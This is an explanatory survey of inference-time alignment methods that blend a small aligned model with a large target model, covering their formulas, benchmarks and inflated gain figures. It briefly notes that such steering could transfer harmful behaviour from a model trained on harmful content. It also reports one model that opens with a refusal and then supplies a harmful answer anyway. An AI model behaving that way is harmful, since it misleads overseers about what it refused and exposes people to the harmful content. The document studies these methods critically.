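# Evaluating inference-time alignment methods across model pairs and tasks

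## What it means to align a model at inference time

Inference-time alignment methods change how a language model behaves while it generates text, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Alignment usually happens earlier, in training, when developers adjust the weights until the model responds to people roughly as intended. One variant of inference-time alignment uses a second model, usually a smaller one that has already gone through alignment training, to influence the first model's text piece by piece.

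### Pretrained and aligned models

A language model writes in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(next token = w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

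Here s_w is the score of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Together these probabilities form the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so changing one word near the start of a reply can change everything after it.

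*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the three phases typically used to train an assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on curated examples, such as instructions with good replies, and preference optimisation makes it more likely to give the replies that people prefer. After pretraining alone, the model is called a pretrained or base model, and after all three phases it is called an aligned model.

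A pretrained model may hold the information it needs and still answer badly. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), it usually fails by repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding unrequested context, or answering in a form that people dislike. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) gives a typical example. Doxa eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than Doxa, and her brother eats one more than the sister; the problem is to find how many slices they eat in total. The pretrained Llama-2-70b, a 2023 Meta model with 70 billion parameters, added 1 + 1 + 1, answered 3 and began repeating the question. When the much smaller Llama-2-7b-chat supplied some of the words, the reply worked through the problem step by step and reached the correct answer, 6.

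Lin and colleagues also measured how much of a reply alignment training changes. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked, at each position, where the pretrained version ranked the token the chat version had chosen. That token was the pretrained model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens whose ranks shifted most were mostly stylistic words like "However" and "Here", along with apologies and refusals. These figures somewhat overstate how well the pretrained model would do alone, because it was always continuing text the chat model had written and never had to recover from a bad start of its own. Still, the finding suggested that if alignment changes only a few tokens, a small aligned model might be able to supply them.

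### Why align during generation

Fei and colleagues mainly want to reduce the computation that alignment requires. Developers run alignment training separately for every size of model in every family, and repeat it for each new family. For one large open model, Tulu 3 405B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took 11,776 hours of computing time on H100 chips. Fei and colleagues propose keeping one small aligned model and using it to guide each new pretrained model.

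Inference-time alignment can also help outsiders who cannot retrain a model because its weights are private. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) show that outsiders can sometimes steer such a model if they can see its output scores. Fine-tuning a model on medical or financial text can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and in *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) aim to restore those refusals without retraining the specialist model. In each case, the method saves training but adds computation to every reply, because a second model has to run as well. Fei and colleagues put the overhead at about 15% in an optimised set-up, while Chawla and colleagues report roughly fivefold overhead at their default setting.

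The target model (also the base or draft model) is the model that a method tries to align. The guidance model (also the nudging or anchor model) is the aligned model that influences the target. Together they form a model pair, written guidance→target. The apple example uses Llama-2-7b-chat→Llama-2-70b, which is a within-family pair because both models belong to the same series. A cross-family pair joins models from different series. The aligned counterpart is the version of the target that its developer aligned by training, which is Llama-2-70b-chat in the apple example.

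Cross-family pairs would save the most work, but model families generally have their own tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens and give each token a number. The same number can stand for different text in two vocabularies, and one tokeniser may keep a word whole where another splits it in two. Chawla and colleagues explain that averaging the two models' probabilities number by number therefore makes no sense. Liu and colleagues' method requires a shared vocabulary. Fei and colleagues pass whole words between the models instead of tokens, which also helped within a family. When the models passed tokens on maths problems, the guidance model often opened with "Sure", the target completed it to "Surely", and the answers usually got worse.

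### What "alignment" means in these papers

In most of this literature, "alignment" has a narrower meaning than it does in AI safety generally. Fei and colleagues state in a footnote that they mean mainly the ability to follow instructions, rather than conformity with human values or norms. By that definition, a higher score on school arithmetic counts as better alignment. Chawla and colleagues mean refusing harmful requests. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) test for both in *To Intervene or Not*, using maths and factual questions alongside safety prompts. Berdoz and colleagues define alignment broadly, as training models to reflect human values and preferences, but measure it with a numerical reward.

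These are different properties, and there is no reason to expect a gain on one to carry over to another. The method also works the same way whether the behavior it transfers is good or bad. Fei and colleagues note that someone could use a small model trained on harmful content to steer a large one.

The label "inference-time alignment" also covers techniques that work quite differently from one another, and *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them along roughly these lines:

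- Blending methods, among them Nudging, proxy tuning, BlendIn and AlignBeam, combine the outputs of two models while the text is being written.
- Reward-model search produces several candidate texts and keeps the one that a separate scoring model ranks highest; its simplest form is best-of-N, with N complete answers, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues used for maths problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021).
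- Activation steering changes the target's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a token, as *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes.

Some methods fit more than one category. AlignBeam blends two models' outputs and then has a small judge model choose among three candidates. Some activation steering takes its signal from a second, aligned model, although *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) points out that this kind of direct transfer requires matching internal dimensions, which in practice limits it to models from the same family.

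### The four scores behind every result

To judge whether a blend of two models has achieved anything, a reader needs four numbers from the same test. Suppose a benchmark with a maximum of 100 points gives these (the figures are invented):

| Score | What produced the answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | the unaligned target model | 10 |
| Guidance alone | the small aligned model | 50 |
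| Combined | both models together | 54 |
| Aligned counterpart | the target after its developer's alignment training | 60 |

Several summaries of this table are correct:

- Absolute gain: 54 − 10 = 44 points.
- Relative gain: 44 / 10 = 440%.
- Gap recovered: (54 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 88%.
- Gain over the guidance model alone: 54 − 50 = 4 points.

The first three make the method look like a near-replacement for alignment training. The fourth makes it look much less impressive, because anyone who can run the combination already has the guidance model and could have scored 50 by running it alone. By the same formula, the guidance model alone "recovers" 80% of the gap, and combining the models adds the other 8 percentage points.

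The other measures aren't wrong, but each has a weakness. Relative gain depends heavily on the baseline's score and on which method is used as the baseline. Gan and colleagues' headline improvement of up to 50% is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15, or five more prompts in a sample of 100. The baseline there is Nudging, an earlier blending method, rather than the target model alone.

Gap recovered, which Liu and colleagues call "gap closed", is 100% when the combination matches the aligned counterpart, and it can go higher. With Llama-2-70b on open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, they report 53.9 for the target alone, 85.1 for the combination and 79.6 for the aligned counterpart, which gives a gap recovered of 121%. The measure becomes unreliable when alignment training made little difference, because the denominator is then close to zero. Fei and colleagues include a task about whether a coin is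 still heads up after several people may have flipped it. Gemma-2-27b, a Google model from 2024, scored 7.6 alone, 42.7 with guidance and 11.3 in its aligned version, so the gap recovered is about 950%. For Llama-2-70b, the aligned version scored lower than the pretrained one (38.3 against 47.7), so although the combination improved on both with 57.4, its gap recovered is about minus 103%. An average of such ratios over several tasks can hide these distortions, so the underlying scores are worth looking up wherever a paper prints them.

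Fei and colleagues report Gemma-2 scores, averaged over 11 tasks, of 12.4 for the target alone, 55.7 for guidance alone, 70.3 for the two combined and 74.4 for the aligned counterpart. The absolute gain is 57.9 points, and the gap recovered is 93%. The gain over the guidance model is 14.6 points, which is much better than in the invented example but about a quarter of the absolute gain.

### The recurring benchmarks

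Six tests come up again and again, and Gan and colleagues use all of them.

- GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems from Cobbe and colleagues, which take several steps of arithmetic to solve.
- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 100 test questions in each; there are four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.
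- TruthfulQA asks questions that are often misleading, such as who "really" caused the 9/11 attacks, and comes in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version.
- ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, which Fei and colleagues class as commonsense reasoning.
- just-eval-instruct, from Lin and colleagues, has 1,000 open-ended prompts, 800 for helpfulness and 200 for safety, and OpenAI's GPT models grade the replies from 1 to 5 on six aspects: helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety.
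- XSTest tests whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.

Gan and colleagues report accuracy between 0 and 1 on five of the tests. For just-eval-instruct, they use only the safety prompts and keep the 1-to-5 grades. A difference of 0.2 is therefore large on the five accuracy tests but small on just-eval-instruct.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model complies with safe prompts and refuses unsafe ones. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"); another places violence in a harmless setting such as a video game. Refusing these prompts counts as over-refusal. The other 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts, most of them made by small edits, such as changing killing a Python process to killing a person. Without them, a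 model that complied with everything would get a perfect score. In the original study, people read every reply and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal declines and then helps anyway, or mixes the two in some other way.

Not all later papers treat the set this way. Chawla and colleagues list XSTest among their benign benchmarks with 450 prompts, which is the size of the full set, including the unsafe prompts. If they ran all 450, some of the refusals they count as over-refusal on XSTest are correct responses to dangerous requests.

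## How the methods combine two models, and what theory predicts

Every blending method needs a rule for choosing a token when its two models disagree. The rules are easiest to compare at a single position, so suppose only four tokens, A to D, can come next. The table shows the probability each model gives them. Only proxy tuning uses the last column, because it needs the guidance model from before and after alignment training. The numbers are hypothetical, and the arithmetic on them and the algebra further down are not from the papers.

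| Token | Target | Guidance | Guidance before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The target's first choice is A. The guidance model's first choice is C, with A close behind.

### Averaging and logit arithmetic

Plain averaging takes the mean of the two models' probabilities for each token. A gets 0.375, C 0.325, B 0.175 and D 0.125, so greedy decoding picks A. Fei and colleagues use this rule as a baseline, averaging over the five most probable tokens at every position.

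Proxy tuning, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds and subtracts raw scores before the softmax:

combined score = s_target + s_tuned − s_untuned

Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule can be written as

P(w) ∝ P_target(w) × P_tuned(w) / P_untuned(w)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Tuning tripled the small model's probability for C, from 0.15 to 0.45, and raised A only from 0.30 to 0.40. After multiplication and rescaling, C has 0.50 and A has 0.39, so proxy tuning picks C.

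Proxy tuning depends on how far tuning moved the small model's probabilities, rather than on which answer the tuned model prefers. Suppose the untuned version had already given C a probability of 0.45, with A at 0.30, B at 0.15 and D at 0.10. Tuning would then have left C's probability unchanged, and proxy tuning would pick A with a probability of 0.50, even though the target and guidance columns are the same as before.

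Multiplication can also promote a token that has a very low probability under the target. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions, which give the final answer after four hash symbols. When they used it to steer untuned Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, over 99.7% of the outputs followed that format.

The sum can also be written as s_tuned + (s_target − s_untuned), which starts from the small tuned model and adds whatever the larger model learned from its larger-scale pretraining. A natural test is therefore whether the combination beats the small tuned model alone.

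### Switching at uncertain positions

Averaging and proxy tuning act at every token position, while nudging leaves most of the text to the target model. In nudging, the target generates text until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, which Fei and colleagues set at 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo. The guidance model then supplies one word, and the target continues.

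In the example, the target's top probability is 0.35. Nudging therefore inserts the guidance model's choice, C, at a threshold of 0.4, but keeps the target's choice, A, at a threshold of 0.3. It doesn't use the target's probability for C, so at the 0.4 threshold it would insert C even if that probability were zero.

The guidance model also determines when the reply ends. Each time it intervenes, it drafts a few tokens. If the draft reaches an end-of-text marker, Nudging adds the whole draft to the reply and stops; otherwise it keeps only the first word.

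Fei and colleagues chose the target's uncertainty as the trigger after comparing pretrained models with their aligned counterparts. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's top token ranked below third in the pretrained model's distribution. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of these positions while flagging only 11% of all positions. At the alignment-related positions it missed, up to a fifth, the pretrained model is fairly confident, but alignment training would still have changed the token. Nudging can't correct these positions directly, and it uses lower thresholds in practice, which can only miss more of them.

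### BlendIn's weight

BlendIn, from Gan and colleagues, keeps the trigger at 0.4 but mixes the two distributions where Nudging would switch. Let b be the target's top probability, g the guidance model's top probability, and t the guidance model's first-choice token. The weight on the guidance model is

α = g / (b + g) + 0.1 × P_target(t)

with a cap at 1. The fraction is the guidance model's share of the two models' combined confidence. The other term is an agreement bonus, which raises the weight slightly if the target also finds t plausible. BlendIn then computes

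P_blend(w) = α × P_guidance(w) + (1 − α) × P_target(w)

and takes the most probable token. In practice Gan and colleagues blend only the 100 most probable tokens from each model, and in cross-family pairs only the tokens that both models share.

In the example, α = 0.45/0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.5825. The blended probabilities are 0.379 for A, 0.346 for C, 0.163 for B and 0.113 for D, so BlendIn picks A where Nudging picks C. The guidance model ranks C only narrowly above A, while the target ranks A above C by a wider margin. BlendIn would pick C only if α were above 0.75.

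Gan and colleagues describe the weighting as quality-aware, but the formula contains only the models' probabilities, so a guidance model that is confidently wrong gets a large weight. Confidence is a good substitute for quality only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that tokens to which it assigns 90% probability are right about 90% of the time.

### When BlendIn and Nudging agree

Suppose the two models' supports do not overlap, so that every token one model considers possible has probability zero in the other. The agreement bonus is then zero, and α = g/(b + g). The two first choices receive these blended probabilities:

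guidance token: α × g = g² / (b + g)

target token: (1 − α) × b = b² / (b + g)

BlendIn therefore takes the guidance token exactly when g is greater than b. Because BlendIn acts only when b is below 0.4, it always takes the guidance token when the guidance model's top probability is 0.4 or more, as Nudging would. The two methods differ only when the guidance model is less confident than the target, in which case BlendIn keeps the target's token. Plain averaging makes the same choice as BlendIn in this situation, because g/2 exceeds b/2 exactly when g exceeds b. The adaptive weight changes the blended probabilities but doesn't change which token is chosen.

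Real distributions overlap to some extent; Gan and colleagues report an average overlap of roughly 50% or more for the pairs they checked. With overlap, the guidance token has to beat every other token in the blend. The worst case for it is a rival that the target rates at b and that receives all of the guidance model's remaining probability, 1 − g, while the target gives the guidance token nothing. Even then the guidance token wins if

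g × (2g − 1) > b²

With b below 0.4, this holds whenever the guidance model gives its first choice a probability g above about 0.63. BlendIn and token-level Nudging with the same trigger must then select the same token, provided it is in the shared vocabulary. They can differ only where both models are fairly unsure, so any difference between their benchmark scores must start there, although one changed token can alter the rest of the reply.

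At those positions BlendIn can also choose a token that neither model ranks first. For example, if the target gives A 0.35, B 0.33 and C 0.02, and the guidance model gives A 0.02, B 0.40 and C 0.45, the blend puts B well ahead at about 0.37. This compromise is useful if both models give B a high probability for good reason, but harmful if B is a mistake they share.

The algebra suggests a control that drops the blending and accepts the guidance token whenever g is greater than b. Gan and colleagues tested a similar discrete filter, which also requires the guidance token to be among the target's top candidates, and it mostly did worse than Nudging. But where the two supports don't overlap, this extra requirement makes the filter reject every guidance token, while BlendIn accepts the high-confidence ones. The test therefore doesn't show whether the confidence comparison alone would match BlendIn.

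### Crossing vocabularies with AlignBeam

The AlignBeam method of Chawla and colleagues can combine models whose vocabularies differ. It takes the guidance model's 50 most probable tokens, turns each into text, and encodes that text with the target's tokeniser. If the result is a single target token, the method mixes the two models' probabilities for it with a fixed weight, 0.5 by default, and rescales at the end. If the text splits into several tokens, the default variant drops it, while another variant keeps the first piece. About 12% of guidance tokens split in cross-family pairs, compared with under 2% when the models share a vocabulary.

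If each of the four tokens in the example converts to a single target token, the result is the plain average, and A ranks first. If C splits in two, the default variant discards it and rescales the others, giving A 0.56, B 0.26 and D 0.19. The default variant can therefore discard the guidance model's most probable token because the target's tokeniser splits it.

The guidance model also determines which tokens are eligible. A token outside its top 50 is excluded, even if the target gives it a probability of 0.9. Setting the guidance weight to zero therefore doesn't recover the target's normal behaviour, because the target is still limited to those 50 tokens. A true baseline requires running the target without the method.

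The rest of the procedure has three phases:

1. The three most probable tokens in the mixture each start a candidate reply. In the example these are A, C and B.
2. AlignBeam extends each candidate greedily by five more mixed tokens, which makes six in total.
3. The target finishes all three candidates alone. A small judge model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rates each for harm from 1 to 5, and AlignBeam returns the safest one that scores 2.5 or lower.

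In one of the paper's figure captions, the judge chooses before the target writes its continuation, but in the main text and pseudocode it chooses afterward. The order matters because a judge that sees only the first six tokens can't detect harm that comes later. In the main experiments, the same model serves as both the judge and the guidance model, so the judge may well miss the same problems the guidance model misses.

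Chawla and colleagues mix only the opening of a reply because earlier work found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. That was not enough for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so they mixed the first 20 tokens for that model.

AlignBeam also has no uncertainty trigger. If the target is a specialist model that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 after a harmful request, Nudging and BlendIn would keep "Sure" because the target is confident. If the guidance model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98, AlignBeam would give "Sorry" at least 0.49 and "Sure" at most 0.46, so the refusal would at least rank first among the candidates.

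### The reward optimum

Proxy tuning can also be derived from a standard way of describing alignment training. Let p₀(y) be the probability that a starting model gives to a complete reply y, and let r(y) be a reward that measures how good the reply is. The aim is a new distribution p that earns a high reward without moving too far from p₀:

maximise: average of r(y) under p − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)), measures how far p has moved from p₀. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β controls the penalty for moving away from p₀.

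To find the optimum, define

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective reduces it to

β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. It multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward.

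This optimum can still give a worse reply the higher probability. Suppose the starting model gives a poor reply probability 0.8 and a good one 0.2, with rewards of 0 and 1. The good reply's probability rises to only about 0.40 at β = 1, and to about 0.65 at β = 0.5. Berdoz and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimum favours the lower-reward reply whenever the starting model's preference for it exceeds the reward difference divided by β. They stress that this happens even with a perfect reward, because the optimum inherits the starting model's biases.

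Their own method, alignment-aware decoding, is designed to remove that inheritance. It compares an aligned model with the same model before preference optimisation and picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor. It considers only tokens whose probability under the aligned model is at least some minimum fraction of the top token's. Without that limit the text tends to degenerate, partly because common words that hold a sentence together are likely under both models, so their probability ratios are near one.

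### Emulated fine-tuning

The formula for the optimum also works backwards. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, start from a pretrained model and its tuned version and define the reward as

r(y) = log(P_tuned(y) / P_pretrained(y))

With β set to 1 and the pretrained model as the starting point, the tuned model is exactly the optimum for this reward. This is true of any tuned model, however its developer trained it. We can't infer from the identity whether the reward is a good one.

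The practical step is to take the reward from a small pair of models and apply it to a large pretrained one:

P(y) ∝ P_large(y) × P_small,tuned(y) / P_small,pretrained(y)

Mitchell and colleagues call this up-scaling. Applying it one token at a time gives the proxy-tuning formula, which Liu and colleagues developed from earlier work on combining "expert" and "anti-expert" models.

The identity holds when all the probabilities come from models of the same size, so it guarantees nothing here. Using the small models' ratio in place of the large model's assumes that tuning would have changed the large model in the same way, which the derivation does not establish.

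Experiments by Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this is partly true. They tested the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families on 256 prompts from each of two datasets, with GPT-4 grading the replies. Combining small-scale tuning with a large pretrained model recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factuality from a small tuned model to a large one. Helpfulness depended more on large-scale tuning, whereas the scale of tuning would have made no difference if the small ratio were a complete substitute.

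Nudging relies on a similar substitution, and Fei and colleagues checked it at the level of tokens. At alignment-related positions, they counted how often the large aligned model's first choice was among the small aligned model's top three:

| Benchmark | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.6% | 87.6% | 38.0% |
| MMLU | 65.4% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| just-eval-instruct | 69.7% | 59.6% | 46.9% |

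Fei and colleagues conclude that small aligned models can stand in for large ones. That seems fair for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 on maths, but for OLMo the large model's choice was missing from the small model's top three tokens more than half the time. Counting any top-three match as agreement is also generous, because Nudging inserts only the small model's first choice. But a different token isn't necessarily worse, since "Here" and "First" may open equally good answers.

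### Why good tokens need not make the best reply

The optimum above is a distribution over complete replies. Sampling from it directly would require Z, a sum over every possible reply, which has too many terms to compute. Mitchell and colleagues instead rescale the probabilities at each token, which changes the distribution they sample from.

A two-token reply shows how, again with hypothetical numbers. The reply can open with X or Y, and the large target gives each a probability of 0.5. Tuning didn't change the small model's probabilities for the first token or for what follows Y. After X, tuning raised the probability of a good ending from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered that of a bad ending from 0.5 to 0.1, so the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. The large target, however, follows X with the bad ending 90% of the time.

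The method works token by token, so it treats the two openings the same and picks X half the time. For complete replies, the total weight after X is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36, while after Y it is 1. The sequence-level optimum therefore opens with X only 0.36/1.36, or about 26%, of the time. The small model does not avoid X because it can recover from it. The large target usually can't, but rescaling at each token does not account for this.

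The two procedures give the same distribution when all three models are the same size, because the pretrained probabilities cancel and the weights at every step add up to exactly one. They differ only when the small pair is applied to a different model, which is the purpose of the method.

The missing ingredient is an estimate of what will follow each token. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the correct step-by-step procedure, which multiplies each token's original probability by exp(v). Here v is the soft value, defined as

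v = log(average of exp(r) over the original model's continuations)

with β absorbed into r. In the two-token example, v is log 0.36 for X and log 1, or zero, for Y.

Madhow and colleagues also bound the damage from estimating v badly. Suppose rewards lie between −B and B. The total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the optimum, which is the largest possible difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes, is at most

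(e^(2B) / 2) × √(sum of the mean squared errors in v over all steps)

The bound shows that errors at different steps add up, but it will often be too loose to be useful, because the distance can never exceed 1 while the multiplier is about 3.7 at B = 1 and about 11,000 at B = 5. The setting covers ordinary language models as long as output length is limited, but the experiments used diffusion models, which generate by refining the output in steps, and did not test blends of two language models.

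AlignBeam can take later text into account without estimating v. Its judge evaluates completed candidates, so it can reject an opening that leads to a bad response. However, it can only choose among three candidates, all of which began with token-level mixing.

### Weighted logarithmic pooling

Proxy tuning gives its three models fixed weights of +1, +1 and −1. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a workshop paper from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), learn the weights instead. Their general formula is

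P(y) ∝ exp(w₁ s₁(y) + w₂ s₂(y) + … + w_m s_m(y))

Each s is either a language model's log-probability for the reply or a score from a reward model. Statisticians call this weighted combination a logarithmic opinion pool. The classical version requires non-negative weights that add up to one, but Wang and colleagues drop both restrictions. A large weight sharpens a reliable model's preferences, and a negative weight reverses those of a model that tends to be wrong.

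Logarithmic pooling behaves differently from averaging when one model gives an output a probability near zero. If the target model gives a harmful opening a probability of 0.9 and a refusal 0.1, while the guidance model gives them 0.001 and 0.999, averaging leaves the harmful opening at 45%. A logarithmic pool with weights of one half reduces it to about 9%. One model can therefore nearly veto an output, which helps if the guidance model is right and does damage if it has wrongly rejected a good answer.

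To calibrate the weights, Wang and colleagues sample several replies to each of a small set of prompts, score every reply with every model, and check which replies are correct. They then adjust the weights to maximise the expected share of correct replies, and keep them fixed. At generation time, one reference model writes n complete replies. The method picks among them with probabilities given by the pooled scores, corrected for the reference model being more likely to write some replies than others. Working with whole replies avoids rescaling at each token, but the method can only select from what the reference model has written.

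One experiment paired the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B with an artificial reward whose accuracy the researchers could set. On multiple-choice science questions, guessing is right about 40% of the time. When the reward's accuracy fell below that level, its best weight became negative, because a signal that is wrong more often than chance helps to rule answers out. BlendIn never assigns a negative weight, and it gives a confident guidance model a large weight however often that model is wrong.

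A second experiment pooled four small language models on GSM8K, using 200 problems for calibration and the other 1,119 for testing. With Gemma-3-1B writing the candidates, Phi-3.5-mini received a weight of 33.9, while the other three weights ranged from −0.04 to 10.2. Phi-3.5-mini was by far the most accurate of the four on its own, at 81.5% against 43.7% for Gemma-3-1B, so the largest weight evidently went to the most useful judge. Calibration required problems with known answers, and the test problems came from the same benchmark, so the results don't show whether the weights would suit another task.

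### Why the models' errors have to differ

When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the candidates itself, every method Wang and colleagues tried improved results only slightly, apparently because the weaker models had little to add.

In a simplified example, the target is unsure at 100 positions, each with one right token. The target's first choice is right at 50 of them, and the guidance model's is right at 60. The table shows two ways this could happen.

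| | Mostly shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 30 |
| Only the target right | 2 | 20 |
| Only the guidance model right | 12 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 38 | 20 |

A rule that always takes the guidance token is right 60 times in either case. A perfect rule for choosing between the two models' first choices would be right 62 times if their errors are mostly shared and 80 times if they are independent. So BlendIn can gain almost nothing by being selective when errors are mostly shared, however good its weights are. It could gain much more when errors are independent, but only if higher confidence indicates the right model. A poor selection rule can also be right fewer than 60 times.

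The same reasoning applies to Nudging over a whole reply, because its threshold is itself a selection rule. For the combination to beat both models, the target should do better where it is confident, and the guidance model should do better where the target is unsure. For example, Fei and colleagues report that on a task of joining the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27b and its small guidance model each scored below 7% alone but 86% together. Each model evidently supplied something the other lacked.

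Liu and colleagues found the opposite with code. Proxy tuning with a small code specialist scored below that specialist alone in three of four comparisons. They suspect that more general pretraining does little to help a model already tuned for a particular domain. If so, the bracket (s_target − s_untuned) in the regrouped formula added little useful knowledge and perhaps some noise.

Gan and colleagues suggest that some pairs fail because both models have difficulty at the same positions. In their account, the guidance model may also be unreliable where the target is uncertain, and a bad suggestion then leads to more uncertain positions and more bad suggestions. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They observed that pairs with high intervention rates tend to score worse, but did not count how often both models were wrong at the same position. A weak guidance model whose errors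 are unrelated to the target's could produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also leave the effect of correlation between models to future work.

A guidance model should therefore agree with the target's aligned counterpart about how to answer if the goal is to imitate alignment training, and make different mistakes from the target if the goal is to outperform both models. Overlap between next-token distributions does not directly measure either property, because two models can agree on a wrong token as easily as on a right one.

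## What the methods' authors report against their baselines

A blend of two models is worth running only if it beats the better of the two alone. The papers introducing these methods mostly lead with other figures, such as the gain over the target model or the share of the gap recovered. Most also report the scores needed to compare the blend with the better model. The gain is often much smaller by that comparison, and in one case it becomes a loss.

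### Emulated fine-tuning (2023)

Mitchell and colleagues tested emulated fine-tuning on Llama-1 with 65 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 70 billion and Falcon with 180 billion, all now several generations old. In each family, a tuned and an untuned 7-billion-parameter model guided the larger one. The prompts were 256 everyday requests to a chatbot and 256 questions about science, history and similar subjects from a Reddit forum. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each reply and estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied.

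The results are scaled so that the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. The combination's score of nearly 0.7 for factuality is therefore a gain over the guidance model alone, a stricter test than measuring the gap recovered from the untuned target. But the scale doesn't show the size of the gap, and 70% of a small difference may not matter much. The main comparison covered four systems, which did not include the untuned target alone. For Llama-1, there was no tuned model of the target's size, so a score of 1 apparently represents a 33-billion-parameter model, about half as large as the target.

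Mitchell and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of paid annotators. On 100 replies from another Falcon model, the two agreed only 61% of the time about whether a reply contained any factual error. Chance agreement would have been about 50%, because GPT-4 found errors in about half of these replies. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests GPT-4 was more careful than the annotators, although the researchers were assessing a judge they had chosen.

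### Proxy tuning and the 88% claim (2024)

Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closes 88.1% of the gap between Llama-2-70b and its chat version, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the guidance model. The figure averages five scores, from AlpacaFarm, ToxiGen, GSM8K and the two versions of TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. The AlpacaFarm score is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's reply over an older OpenAI model's reply on 805 open-ended instructions. ToxiGen checks whether a model continues a list of hateful statements, here with 2,800 prompts.

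| Benchmark | Target | Guidance | Combined | Aligned counterpart | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic replies (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

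The last column averages 87.3%, slightly below the published figure but close enough to confirm the claim. Llama-2-7b-chat, the smallest chat model, averages 76% alone, so running three models together added about 11 percentage points.

The combination beat the guidance model on every measurement except ToxiGen, where the guidance model had already reached zero. The largest improvement was 9 points on GSM8K, but the combination was also furthest behind the aligned counterpart there, by almost 20 points.

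On TruthfulQA, the chat models received a system message asking for honest and harmless answers, both alone and in the combination. When the target ran alone, it received only the question, so some of its apparent shortfall may come from the missing message.

Proxy tuning did less well with code. Liu and colleagues used CodeLlama-7B-Python to steer Llama-2-13b on 164 Python problems and raised the target's score from 33.7 to 65.7. The score measures the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. The paper's introduction cites this 32-point improvement, but CodeLlama-7B-Python alone scored 68.9. With the 70-billion-parameter target, the combination scored 70.7, which is 1.8 points more than CodeLlama-7B-Python alone, while a CodeLlama model of the target's size scored 89.2.

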